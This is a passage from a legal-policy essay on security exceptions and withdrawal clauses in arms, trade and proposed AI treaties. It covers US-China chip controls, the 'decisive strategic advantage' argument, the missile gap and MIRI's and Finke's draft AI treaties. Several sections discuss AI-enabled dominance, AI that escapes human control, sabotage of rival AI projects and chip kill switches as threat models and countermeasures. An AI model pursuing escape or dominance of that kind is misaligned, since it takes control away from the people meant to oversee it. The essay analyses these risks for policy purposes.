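The wartime rule has the opposite effect to the threshold version of national-interest primacy. Under the Ottawa Convention, five countries at peace could leave because they feared an invasion, but the country being invaded could not.

The rule makes sense because a ban on a weapon of war does little good if a party can drop it when war starts, which is when the people it protects need it most. The Geneva Conventions postpone withdrawal during a conflict for the same reason.

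But governments can foresee that a war would prevent them from leaving. Suppose a state thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of being invaded in the next ten years and would want mines only in that event. If it could leave during a war, it would have little reason to leave now, since waiting would delay its use of mines by at most the six months' notice. Under Article 20(3), waiting could leave it unable to use mines for the whole war. The same would happen if it had given notice but war began before the six months ended. The cautious course is therefore to leave early, even though the invasion will probably never happen. Delval and Rogers give this as part of the explanation for the five withdrawals, since those governments could see Ukraine's predicament and left while they lawfully could.

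Strict exit rules work best when governments do not expect to want the banned weapon, or when their likely enemies have accepted the same ban. Neither was true for the states on Russia's border. Poland told the other parties that "effective disarmament cannot be one-sided". Kolb adds that strict exit rules may discourage states from joining such treaties at all.

The NPT takes the opposite approach, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal in more than half a century. The open exit may not be why other states have stayed, because a country that leaves the NPT risks sanctions or an attack, whereas the five that left the mine ban faced little more than criticism. But the open exit also lets a government leave during a crisis, when a new nuclear weapon would be most dangerous.

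Drafters could try a middle course, an option also open to those writing withdrawal clauses for proposed AI agreements. A mine treaty might let a party invaded by a mine-using enemy lay self-destructing mines, provided that it maps every field, reports to the other parties and clears the ground afterwards. States that border such an enemy would then have less reason to leave the treaty in peacetime. But states would lay more mines during a war, and the parties would dispute each time who had invaded whom.

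## Does falling behind in a strategic technology count as a security threat?

The states that left the mine ban feared an army that had already invaded one of their neighbours. When governments restrict trade in advanced chips or AI, the danger they describe is often less definite: a rival is catching up or has moved ahead. This worry can mean three different things:

1. A rival will use the technology militarily, for example to guide weapons or break into defence networks.
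2. A rival will gain a lead so large and lasting that nobody can resist it afterwards.
3. One's own industry will lose sales, factories and skilled workers to foreign competitors.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. Intelligence about a rival's armed forces can support the claim of military use. The claim about a lasting lead depends on forecasts of how the technology will develop and how fast others can copy it. Trade statistics can show that an industry is falling behind, but not that anyone is in danger.

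Officials often combine the claim that their country must stay ahead in a technology with claims about specific security threats. In September 2022, three weeks before the United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China, the national security adviser Jake Sullivan said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Matthew Axelrod, a senior Commerce Department official, later justified a further round of controls differently, saying they would impede China's military modernisation, its programmes for weapons of mass destruction and its ability to repress human rights. Evidence for Axelrod's reasons would not by itself show that a country needs the largest possible lead.

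### The chip controls and China's complaint

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips, supercomputer components and chipmaking equipment. The rule also limited the help American companies and individuals could give Chinese chipmakers. It applied to some goods made abroad with American technology, so a factory in a third country might need an American licence to sell to China. The Bureau generally presumed it would refuse such licences.

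China complained to the WTO that December, in a case known as DS615. It relied mainly on GATT Article I, which requires a member to give every other member the best treatment it gives any country, and Article XI, which bans most restrictions on the quantity of imports and exports. China noted that the American control list had 2,800 items, compared with about 1,800 under multilateral arrangements such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also quoted the American export control statute on maintaining the country's "leadership" in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. China argued that this showed the United States was using security as a cover for preserving its technological edge.

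The United States replied in January 2023 that national security is a political matter that the WTO cannot review or resolve. China has since expanded its complaint three times, but the dispute had not reached a panel when Jaffe examined it in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (2026). He considers the legality of the controls a close question. On their face, Articles I and XI seem to prohibit them, but neither the GATT's members nor a WTO panel has found that export controls violated those articles. In 1949 Czechoslovakia brought a similar complaint against American controls, and the other members rejected it with little explanation. If a panel did find a breach, the outcome would depend on Article XXI, the security exception.

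### Supplying a foreign army

Jaffe thinks the United States should rely on the clause of Article XXI that covers military supplies. It applies to trade in arms, and to trade in other goods carried on "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". Under this clause, the United States would not have to prove an emergency. The panel in the Hong Kong labelling case also implied that the clause calls for a less searching review, since it describes a kind of trade and does not require a situation of any particular gravity.

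No panel has applied the clause. The legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda has proposed a test based on how likely the goods are to reach a military establishment, how militarily sensitive and widely used they are, and whether the country restricting them is involved in military tension. On Ikeda's account, chips built to military specifications might count as "implements of war". For ordinary commercial chips, a government would need evidence that armed forces are obtaining them. Jaffe finds such evidence in a January 2024 Reuters report that Chinese military and government bodies had acquired Nvidia chips despite the American ban.

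The report is good evidence that some chips reach the Chinese army, but it is weaker support for restricting nearly all advanced chips. The clause refers to the purpose of the trade, and a company that sells processors to an online shop isn't supplying an army, even if a few later end up with one. The United States would answer that chips are small and easy to resell, so nobody can reliably tell a civilian sale from a military one. Since the panels let each member judge what is necessary, it could add that it may decide how broad a control it needs.

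Czechoslovakia raised this problem in 1949, arguing that if goods counted whenever they added to a country's military potential, "practically everything" would qualify. Because soldiers need bread, a loose reading would let a government block grain exports to a rival in peacetime. Ikeda's test sensibly excludes grain, which is not militarily sensitive and mostly feeds civilians. Advanced AI chips are much more militarily sensitive, though most of their buyers are also civilian.

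A government cannot rely on the military-supply clause if its real concern is keeping its technological lead. If the United States wanted to slow the whole Chinese AI industry, including firms with no military customers, it could not describe all the trade it restricted as supplying a military.

### Is rivalry an emergency?

The clause on war and other emergencies in international relations lets governments restrict any goods, but Jaffe expects it to be the hardest part of the American defence. In the steel cases, general concerns about military supply and critical infrastructure did not amount to an emergency. The Hong Kong panel required a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations. Such an emergency need not involve military interests, but military interests are not necessarily enough to create one.

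China and the United States distrust each other deeply but keep making deals. In September 2025 the United States extended its trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its blacklist. It then agreed to pause the extension for a year in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals. A panel that treated tax and parcel agreements as evidence against an emergency in Hong Kong would surely consider this deal too. The deal also weakens the claim that the extension was indispensable, but it doesn't show that the extension had no security purpose, since governments also trade away weapons that serve one.

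The looser standard from *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, which includes "heightened tension or crisis", would suit the United States better. Military tension over Taiwan might satisfy it, and the controls would then easily pass the plausible-link test, since advanced chips can strengthen an army. So the emergency defence depends largely on which standard a future panel adopts. The defence would also have to rest on the tension itself, because a rival's faster progress is not a crisis in relations between states.

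### Subsidies for chip factories

The claim about industry is the weakest. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $52.7 billion, mainly to bring chip production back to the United States. *Chip Security* (Kim, 2025), in the Harvard National Security Journal, uses the Act to test whether a government can defend an industrial subsidy at the WTO on security grounds.

Kim takes the security argument seriously. Nearly all American military systems need chips, and about three-quarters of the world's supply comes from East Asia. A shortage in 2021 kept 7.7 million cars from being built worldwide and cost the American economy an estimated $240 billion. Congress debated the Act partly as a security law, and it bars companies that take the money from expanding production in China.

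Kim nevertheless concludes that the Act would breach the GATT's rules against discrimination and that neither the general exceptions nor Article XXI would justify it. He reads the panels as confining the emergency clause to war or a complete severance of relations. The panels' wording is slightly less strict, since a near-breakdown in relations can be enough. The Act would probably fail on either reading, because Congress was responding to a shortage and a long-term dependence, and the United States had good relations with its main suppliers, Taiwan and South Korea.

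It is debatable whether the grants breach the GATT, because Article III allows governments to pay subsidies exclusively to domestic producers. If they do, the timing of the exception is a problem. The Act is meant to guard against a war or blockade in East Asia that would cut off the supply of chips. Such a crisis would clearly be an emergency, so the exception would apply, but a chip factory takes years to build, and a government that waited until then to fund one would be too late.

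The best answer is that the GATT leaves governments other ways to prepare. A government can stockpile chips, pay for military production, spread its purchases among several friendly countries and subsidise factories without discriminating against foreign goods. These measures cost more than a law that also favours home industry, but a treaty duty would mean little if governments could set it aside whenever compliance was expensive. Moreover, governments had spent or promised about $380 billion on chips by 2024, according to Kim, so part of the advantage each one bought only offset its rivals' spending.

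### The same fears as a plea of necessity

If its Article XXI defense failed, the United States might plead necessity. It would first have to persuade a tribunal that the GATT allows the plea even though it has its own security exception. It would then need to show that the controls were the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril.

Falling behind in a strategic technology is most plausibly a grave peril when the technology has military uses, since a better-armed rival could kill many people in a war. But the peril is the attack, and a rival's stronger army makes an attack possible, not certain or near. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice required a distant danger to be nearly certain. If China were massing ships for an invasion and needed a particular shipment of chips to guide its missiles, stopping that shipment might qualify. A standing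 control on a whole class of technology would be much harder to defend.

The United States also has other means, such as licensing sales to buyers it has checked, inspecting where the chips end up, strengthening its own defences or negotiating limits on military AI. It could object that inspections fail when the buyer's government hides the chips. That objection is reasonable for military buyers but less convincing for a laptop maker or a hospital. A tribunal that followed the approach in the *CMS* case would consider each measure separately.

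Advocates of the claim about a lasting lead describe the gravest danger, the loss of independence, but they can seldom say when it will arrive or prove that it must. The claim about industry usually fails because the harm is not grave enough. Argentina's collapse in 2001 showed that an economic crisis can threaten essential interests, at least in the view of the *LG&E* tribunal, but a shrinking share of the chip market is far less serious than the riots and 25 per cent unemployment Argentina suffered.

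| Claim | Military-supply clause | Emergency clause | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival will use the technology militarily | Plausible for goods likely to reach its forces | Only in a grave crisis between the states | Only if serious harm is near or certain |
| A rival will gain a lasting lead | Fails, except for the military part of the trade | Fails without a separate crisis | Grave enough, but very hard to prove imminent |
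| One's own industry will lose ground | Fails, unless it supplies the armed forces | Fails without a separate crisis | Usually fails on gravity and on other means |

A state can leave the WTO without meeting any such threshold. It must give six months' notice but doesn't have to give a reason. However, it would lose all its WTO trading rights along with the obligation it objected to.

### The argument that a lead means survival

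The strongest version of the second claim is usually described in terms of a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a technological or other advantage great enough to allow complete world domination. If advanced AI can confer such an advantage, a state that falls behind loses a market and may also permanently lose the ability to defend itself.

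Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang developed the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). It starts with AI that can do AI research. Each such system could help build a better one, so a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking.

A nuclear-armed state deters attack by being able to strike back after a first strike. A rival with vastly better AI might find its hidden submarines and mobile launchers, disable its command systems through cyberattacks, or build defences that stop the few missiles left after a first strike. The weaker state's arsenal would then no longer protect it. On this argument, a state should also fear that a rival will lose control of its AI, because that could endanger everyone, including the rival.

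This account also complicates the requirement of imminence. If the decisive change happens inside a data centre over a few months, outsiders may be unable to respond by the time they can prove it. The Court's demand for near-certainty would then rule out acting while action could still help. This is the best objection to applying the ordinary legal tests to AI, and it is a serious one, because those tests assume that a danger becomes clearer before it becomes unstoppable.

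But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't conclude that a state should race to dominate. They expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems close to a monopoly, first covertly and then, if necessary, by attacking data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compare it to nuclear deterrence. They also want states to keep AI chips away from terrorists and build more chips at home. Their argument supports stopping anyone from gaining a monopoly. A government that uses it to justify seeking the largest possible lead gives its rivals the same reason to feel threatened.

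### Doubts about decisive advantage

The argument has several steps, and its conclusion is only as likely as all of them being true together. The figures below are invented, and each assumes that the steps above it are true.

| Link | Cautious guess | Alarmed guess |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes powerful enough to give a decisive advantage | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The rival gets there first | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Its lead lasts long enough to use | 0.3 | 0.6 |
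| It uses the lead to end other states' independence | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance of losing independence | 2.25% | 19.2% |

If losing independence counts as a harm of 100, as in the earlier example, the expected harm is 2.25 on the cautious guesses and 19.2 on the alarmed ones. An expected-harm threshold of 5 would therefore permit a breach only on the alarmed guesses, even though no single guess differs by more than 0.3 between the two sets. If chip controls cut the chance that the rival gets there first by 0.1, they would lower the total danger by 0.75 percentage points on the cautious guesses and 3.84 on the alarmed ones. The benefit to weigh against the breach is this reduction, which is much smaller than the total danger.

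The third link is probably the weakest. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until 1949, but it could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union. Rivals can copy software, hire researchers and steal designs. Deterrence may also be harder to defeat than the argument assumes. An attacker would have to find nearly every submarine and launcher at once, because even a few surviving warheads could destroy several of its cities. A government could hardly test such an attack beforehand, however good its AI.

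Defenders of the argument can reply that the American monopoly involved a few dozen bombs and slow aircraft, whereas a decisive AI advantage would, by definition, include the means to prevent retaliation. This reply is true but does little to support the argument, because the definition assumes the point in dispute.

### The missile gap

Governments have been badly wrong about technological races before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. American intelligence agencies estimated in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this supposed "missile gap".

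In September 1961, using photographs from new spy satellites, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The United States was ahead. Earlier analysts had looked at how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, with little evidence of how many they were producing. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the error by boasting that his country turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, tended to give the highest estimates.

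If the United States had broken a treaty in 1958 to meet this threat, it would have acted sincerely, on its best official intelligence, against a danger that did not exist. Its build-up would also have been hard to reverse, because the Soviet Union had good reason to respond. Both points support the requirement that a state establish a peril objectively, since even an honest and widely shared fear of a rival's progress can be wrong by a factor of twenty.

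However, one case can't prove that such estimates are always too high. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. In the mid-1960s American analysts repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. This record is a better reason to check a rival's capabilities than to worry less about them. The satellites settled the argument in 1961, but AI has no obvious equivalent, because outsiders can test a model that a rival sells but not one it keeps secret.

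### China's controls and the San Francisco Declaration

China used much the same reasoning as the United States on 16 October 2026, when two of its ministries published draft export controls on 40 technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 23 of them concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The draft would prohibit exports of 14 of the technologies and restrict the other 26.

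*China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that the ban would cover the core technology of large AI models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents meant for national defence or critical information infrastructure. China could also restrict exports of models with certain world-leading capabilities or at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) adds that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through programming interfaces. A foreign company could therefore still pay to use a Chinese model that runs in China.

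The Chinese commerce ministry said the measures would prevent "misuse and abuse" and keep AI under human control. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any particular country. But the draft mixes the three claims as freely as American policy does. Restricting the export of defence agents is a military precaution, while restricting models because they lead the world protects China's lead. The entries on making polysilicon, the raw material of solar panels, are hard to explain except as protection for an industry that China dominates.

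These controls put China in an awkward position as a complainant. In DS615 it accuses the United States of stretching the concept of security to preserve its technological lead, yet Chinese analysts now defend the draft as a way to stop the outflow of core technologies. The two positions do not strictly conflict, because the GATT covers goods and may not cover a licence or model weights sent over the internet. China also told the panel in the Russian transit case that members should invoke security in good faith, subject to review. Still, if a panel accepted that a state may restrict exports to keep its lead, China could rely on that ruling as easily as the United States could.

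A month later the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain (Times of Oman, *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*, 2026). The signatories agreed to protect the technologies and infrastructure behind advanced AI, to reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers, and to set up five working groups. 박's Korean report *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (2026) describes the pact as an answer to China's influence over AI supply chains. According to the same report, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden expected to sign the following week.

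The declaration belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, in which Bean defends the initiative, acknowledges that critics have called it non-binding and unfocused. The declaration appears to be a political commitment, so it gives its signatories no new right to depart from WTO rules. But it defines sensitive technology very broadly, as any technology that a hostile actor could use to gain a significant military or intelligence advantage, create "undue economic leverage", or endanger national or economic security. The signatories also affirmed that economic security is fundamental to national security.

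Treating economic weakness as a security threat is sometimes reasonable. A state that depends on one hostile supplier for an essential material can face real coercion, as Chinese restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony have shown. But if every economic weakness is a security matter, there is no longer a distinction between being in danger and being outcompeted, and the threshold drops to its lowest level. A country that signs the declaration and later invokes security at the WTO would still have to show a panel which military establishment the goods would supply or what emergency exists.

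*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, predictably accused the declaration's signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" in the name of security and of blockading the AI supply chain. Each side can now cite the other's restrictions as proof that it needs its own. When the United States tightened its chip controls in December 2024, China banned exports of the three minerals to it, and American officials could then cite the ban as a reason to reduce their dependence on China. If a state can meet the threshold by citing its rival's response to its own measures, the threshold will not restrain either state for long.

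## How do AI agreements, existing and proposed, provide for security threats?

Governments have also begun to make agreements about AI itself. The simplest way for them to handle security is to exclude it. A state that relies on the GATT's security exception has to connect its measure with a war, an arms shipment or another listed circumstance. An exclusion, by contrast, puts a whole field of activity outside the agreement at all times, so a state doesn't have to show any threat.

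### Two laws that leave security out

In September 2024 the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened for signature the first treaty devoted to AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life, from design to retirement. Article 3 leaves out:

- **National security.** A party need not apply the Convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests".
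- **National defence.** These matters are outside the Convention altogether, whatever a party would prefer.
- **Research.** The Convention does not cover work on systems that nobody can use yet, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the security exclusion applies to an activity only as far as it relates to national security, whoever carries it out. It therefore also applies to a company working for an intelligence agency. If an intelligence service uses a face-recognition system to follow suspected spies and the police use the same system to find shoplifters, the Convention covers only the police use. It also covers ordinary police work against threats to public security, unless national security is at stake.

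The defence exclusion, by contrast, takes its wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work. It illustrates Stoyanova's point in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that readers need to understand the treaty in the context of the organisation that negotiated it.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the convention's security exclusion a "blanket exemption". While governments were still negotiating the convention, ECNL (2023), a European centre for civil-society law, contrasted that approach with existing human rights treaties, which let states restrict rights for national security only through lawful, necessary and proportionate measures.

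The Convention's national security exemption fully covers the Convention's own duties, such as transparency and oversight, but it does not remove other legal obligations. Article 3(2) states the understanding that exempt activities will comply with international law, including human rights law. An intelligence agency that uses AI to read private messages must still comply with the European Convention on Human Rights if its state is a party to that treaty.

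The security exclusion, though, sets about the lowest threshold possible. It does not require a threat to reach any minimum gravity, likelihood or imminence, and a state that uses it need not notify anyone or say when it will stop. The text does not add "which it considers", so a party is not formally the only judge of what relates to its security, but in practice no court can correct its judgment, because Article 29 leaves disputes to negotiation or another peaceful method the parties choose. A party can also leave the agreement at any time on about three months' notice, without giving a reason.

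These duties do not yet bind anyone. By October 2026 the Convention had 21 signatories, including the United States and Britain but not China, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the European Union had ratified it. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a law, not a treaty, but it applies in all 27 member states, and the EU has declared that it will use the Act to apply the Convention to private companies. Article 2(3) of the Act leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. It also excludes AI systems sold or used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes, as well as systems outside the EU market whose output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes.

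The word "exclusively" makes this exclusion narrower than the Convention's. A company that sells one face-recognition product to both an army and a chain of supermarkets has to comply with the Act. A version built only for the army falls outside the Act, but the Act applies if the police later use that version to investigate ordinary crime.

Excluding national security is defensible in laws like these because other human rights law still covers much of what they omit. But the same exclusion would defeat an agreement to limit dangerous AI. If states capped the size of AI training runs but exempted national defence, a government could exceed the cap by moving its largest project to its defence ministry.

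### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

China and the United States, which lead the world in AI, have taken first steps together. On 26 September 2026, after a three-day summit in Washington, both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) notes that the Chinese statement was a single page with few details.

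Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a television interview the next day, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

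Later in the interview Bessent described a narrower rule, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An AI system that picks individual targets during a battle a general has already ordered would break the wider rule but perhaps not this one. It is also unclear whether being involved means approving each strike, approving a plan weeks earlier, or merely being able to stop the system. Bessent did not say whether missile defence systems, which may have only seconds to react, would be exempt. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work.

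None of this appears to be legally binding. The September steps rest on the two governments' statements of their plans. The military memorandum might bind them once they sign it, depending on its terms. A spoken agreement can be binding in international law if the parties mean it to be, but nothing in Bessent's account suggests that they did, and he mentions no written text.

Either government could therefore abandon these steps without needing a legal excuse. That is a weakness in an incident channel, which is most useful when relations are worst. In August 2022 China cancelled several military talks with the United States to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives.

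Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. In the same interview, he argued that American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The two governments can evidently make small promises about AI while they compete over it. A binding limit on their most advanced systems would require them to give up far more, and they would want to know how they could withdraw before accepting one.

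### Why treaties contain escape clauses

The political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner explained the appeal of escape clauses in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). Their model concerns trade, where governments cannot foresee how strongly their own industries will demand protection in a given year. If a treaty makes no allowance for this, a government under unusual pressure breaks it. An escape clause lets the government suspend its promise temporarily and then return to complying, provided that it accepts a penalty known to everyone in advance.

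Treaty drafters must decide how heavy a burden to place on a state that invokes the escape clause. Suppose that each year the pressure on a state to depart from the treaty is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10, and that the burden of invoking the clause is *k* on the same scale. The state invokes the clause whenever the pressure exceeds *k*, so for any *k* between 0 and 10 it does so with probability (10 − *k*)/10. That probability is 80% at *k* = 2 and 20% at *k* = 8.

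A state can also break the treaty outright. Suppose this brings a loss of 9, because it ends the treaty and all its future benefits. The table assumes that two states face independent pressures.

| Cost of the clause | Each state invokes it | Both comply | Under extreme pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every year | Never | The state invokes the clause |
| 2 | 80% of years | 4% of years | The state invokes the clause |
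| 8 | 20% of years | 64% of years | The state invokes the clause |
| 12 | Never | 81% of years, while the treaty lasts | The state breaks the treaty |

If escape is too easy, the treaty hardly changes anyone's behaviour. At *k* = 2, each state complies only in its calmest years, and both comply at once in just one year out of 25.

States won't use an escape clause if they lose more by using it than by breaking the treaty. At *k* = 12, a state with a pressure of 9.5 would lose 12 by suspending its promise but only 9 by breaking the treaty, so it breaks the treaty. Each of the two states does this in 10% of years, so the chance that the treaty lasts ten years is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

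The best cost in this example is just under 9. At that cost, each state invokes the clause in slightly more than 10% of years, almost exactly when it would otherwise have broken the treaty. The clause barely changes how often a state departs from the treaty, but the treaty now survives each lapse.

This account of trade agreements is convincing, but it is harder to apply to dangerous AI. Making a state accept a loss when it departs from an agreement shows how much it wants to depart, but not why. A government whose chip companies are lobbying hard may accept the loss as readily as one that fears an attack. The threshold version of national-interest primacy requires a threat of the right kind, so it would need to test a state's reasons as well as impose a loss.

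The other problem is that the model assumes lapses are tolerable. If a state removes a tariff after a year, its partner has only lost some sales. If a year's lapse lets a state train an AI system that nobody can control, the harm may be irreversible. Even with the cost set just under 9, the chance that at least one of the two states lapses within ten years is about 88%. A clause that works well for trade would almost certainly fail against a permanent danger. Drafters can raise the cost of departure much further, reduce the pressure to depart, or prevent a departing state from doing the dangerous thing.

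### The institute's draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. Superintelligence here means AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building it until it can be built safely, which might take decades.

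The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, a limit somewhat below what some well-known models of 2025 needed. It would also move any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored buildings. Owners could keep using the chips to run existing AI, under inspection.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would not exempt armed forces from its limit. They recognise that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring of their data centres. To accommodate this concern, they would allow less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites, but inspectors would still have to verify that nobody was using the chips there for dangerous AI.

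Article XV deals with leaving, and at first it looks familiar. The treaty has no end date, and its supreme-interests clause has the same self-judging test that North Korea and the United States used to leave arms treaties. The conditions attached to it are new:

1. The state must give 12 months' notice, compared with three under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
2. During those months it must help inspectors confirm that it will be unable to develop or use dangerous AI after it leaves.
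3. It must hand over all its covered chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or disable them permanently.
4. After leaving, it remains open to what the draft calls protective actions.

Protective actions under Article XII range from cyberattacks and chip seizures to military strikes on AI hardware. A party may take them against any state, member or not, if it has credible evidence that the state is trying to build superintelligence or is about to start. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the party must publicly explain its purpose and say when it will stop. Other members agree not to treat a proper action as a provocation.

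Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the surrender of equipment goes further than any earlier withdrawal clause they readily found. Their draft also allows limits on how many AI chips members produce, to keep a state from joining, building up a chip industry and then leaving with it. They also mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut off the other's chips.

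### Does the draft leave a real right to leave?

MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes Article XV as a process for "orderly withdrawal". Comparing a state's position before and after withdrawal would show what it stands to gain.

| | Member | Former member |
|---|---|---|
| Large groups of AI chips | May use them under monitoring | Has surrendered or disabled them |
| New AI chips from members | May buy them, with tracking | Members do not sell to it |
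| Foreign inspectors | Must admit them | May refuse |
| Training above the limit | Breaks the treaty and risks protective action | Breaks no treaty duty but risks protective action |
| Complaints about protective actions | May use the treaty's procedure | Has no standing under it |

A former member is worse off than a member in most respects. It gets rid of the inspectors, but it loses its AI industry, and the activity the treaty was mainly meant to prevent remains as dangerous for it as before.

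Withdrawal would help a state against only some threats. If an outsider were close to building superintelligence, withdrawal would leave the state without chips and no safer. If another member were cheating, the state could do more by staying and using the treaty's inspections and penalties. Withdrawal would help mainly if the inspections were the threat, for example because a rival was using them to spy on military computers. Even then, the state would have to accept inspectors for another year and give up the computers it wanted to protect.

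So the draft lets a state quit the organisation but gives it hardly any right to escape the limit. In the terms of the example above, using the clause is more burdensome than almost any state would accept. Rosendorff and Milner's model predicts that such a clause will go unused and a state under great pressure will break the treaty instead.

A state that breached the draft agreement would probably do so secretly. Suppose that lawful withdrawal means a loss of 8, because the state gives up its chips, while a secret breach means a loss of 12 if others discover it and nothing if they don't. Lawful withdrawal then has the smaller expected loss only if the chance of discovery is above 8/12, or two-thirds. The real threshold would be higher, because a state that cheats successfully also gets the AI system it wanted, and a state that withdraws lawfully does not. Deterring a secret breach therefore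 depends on detection, for which the draft provides chip tracking, protection for whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. But inspecting a suspected site requires the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own site and leave the other to rely on its intelligence services.

The surrender of chips is at least legally coherent, because it happens during the notice period, while the state is still a party and bound by what it accepted. Protective action against a state that has left is much harder to justify. A treaty cannot impose duties on states outside it without their consent, and the ban on aggression is a peremptory norm, so members could not authorise an unlawful attack by agreeing among themselves not to object.

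Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, and argue that self-defence may require pre-emptive action because superintelligence could develop so quickly. But Article 51 refers to a state that suffers an armed attack, and lawyers who accept self-defence against an imminent attack usually expect the attack itself to be close. Their draft would allow action when a state is about to begin work that might one day cause a catastrophe. The draft also cites the Security Council's powers as a precedent. Those powers would provide a sound legal basis only if the Council approved the action, which either the United States or China could veto.

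A defender of the draft can reply that a free exit would be absurd. If a state could build superintelligence after 12 months' notice, and doing so might kill everyone, the treaty would only delay the danger. The defender can also cite several judges of the International Court of Justice, who suggested in 1996 that one state's survival cannot justify endangering all the others. This reply is strong for anyone who shares the draft's view of the danger, but it supports strict conditions on leaving, not the supreme-interests wording, which suggests that a threatened state may free itself from the treaty. The draft would be clearer if it called Article XV a procedure for giving up AI hardware and provided separately for a member whose security had worsened.

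### Four months' notice

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, gives more weight to the right to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a hypothetical treaty between China and the members of NATO that caps the computing power used to train an AI system. Finke assumes that no member can switch off another's chips and that states comply mainly to protect their reputations. He thinks states are more likely to violate the treaty if it leaves them too little sovereignty. Rosendorff and Milner's model relies on much the same reasoning.

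The treaty would last five years. In that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the cap, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and serious damage to society. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Until then, any member could leave because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

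Finke bases the four months on the threat that a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre. Members would then need to be free of the cap in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction time for the largest kind of data centre is 12 months, but one advanced facility took only about four, so Finke uses four. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that the political scientists Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied.

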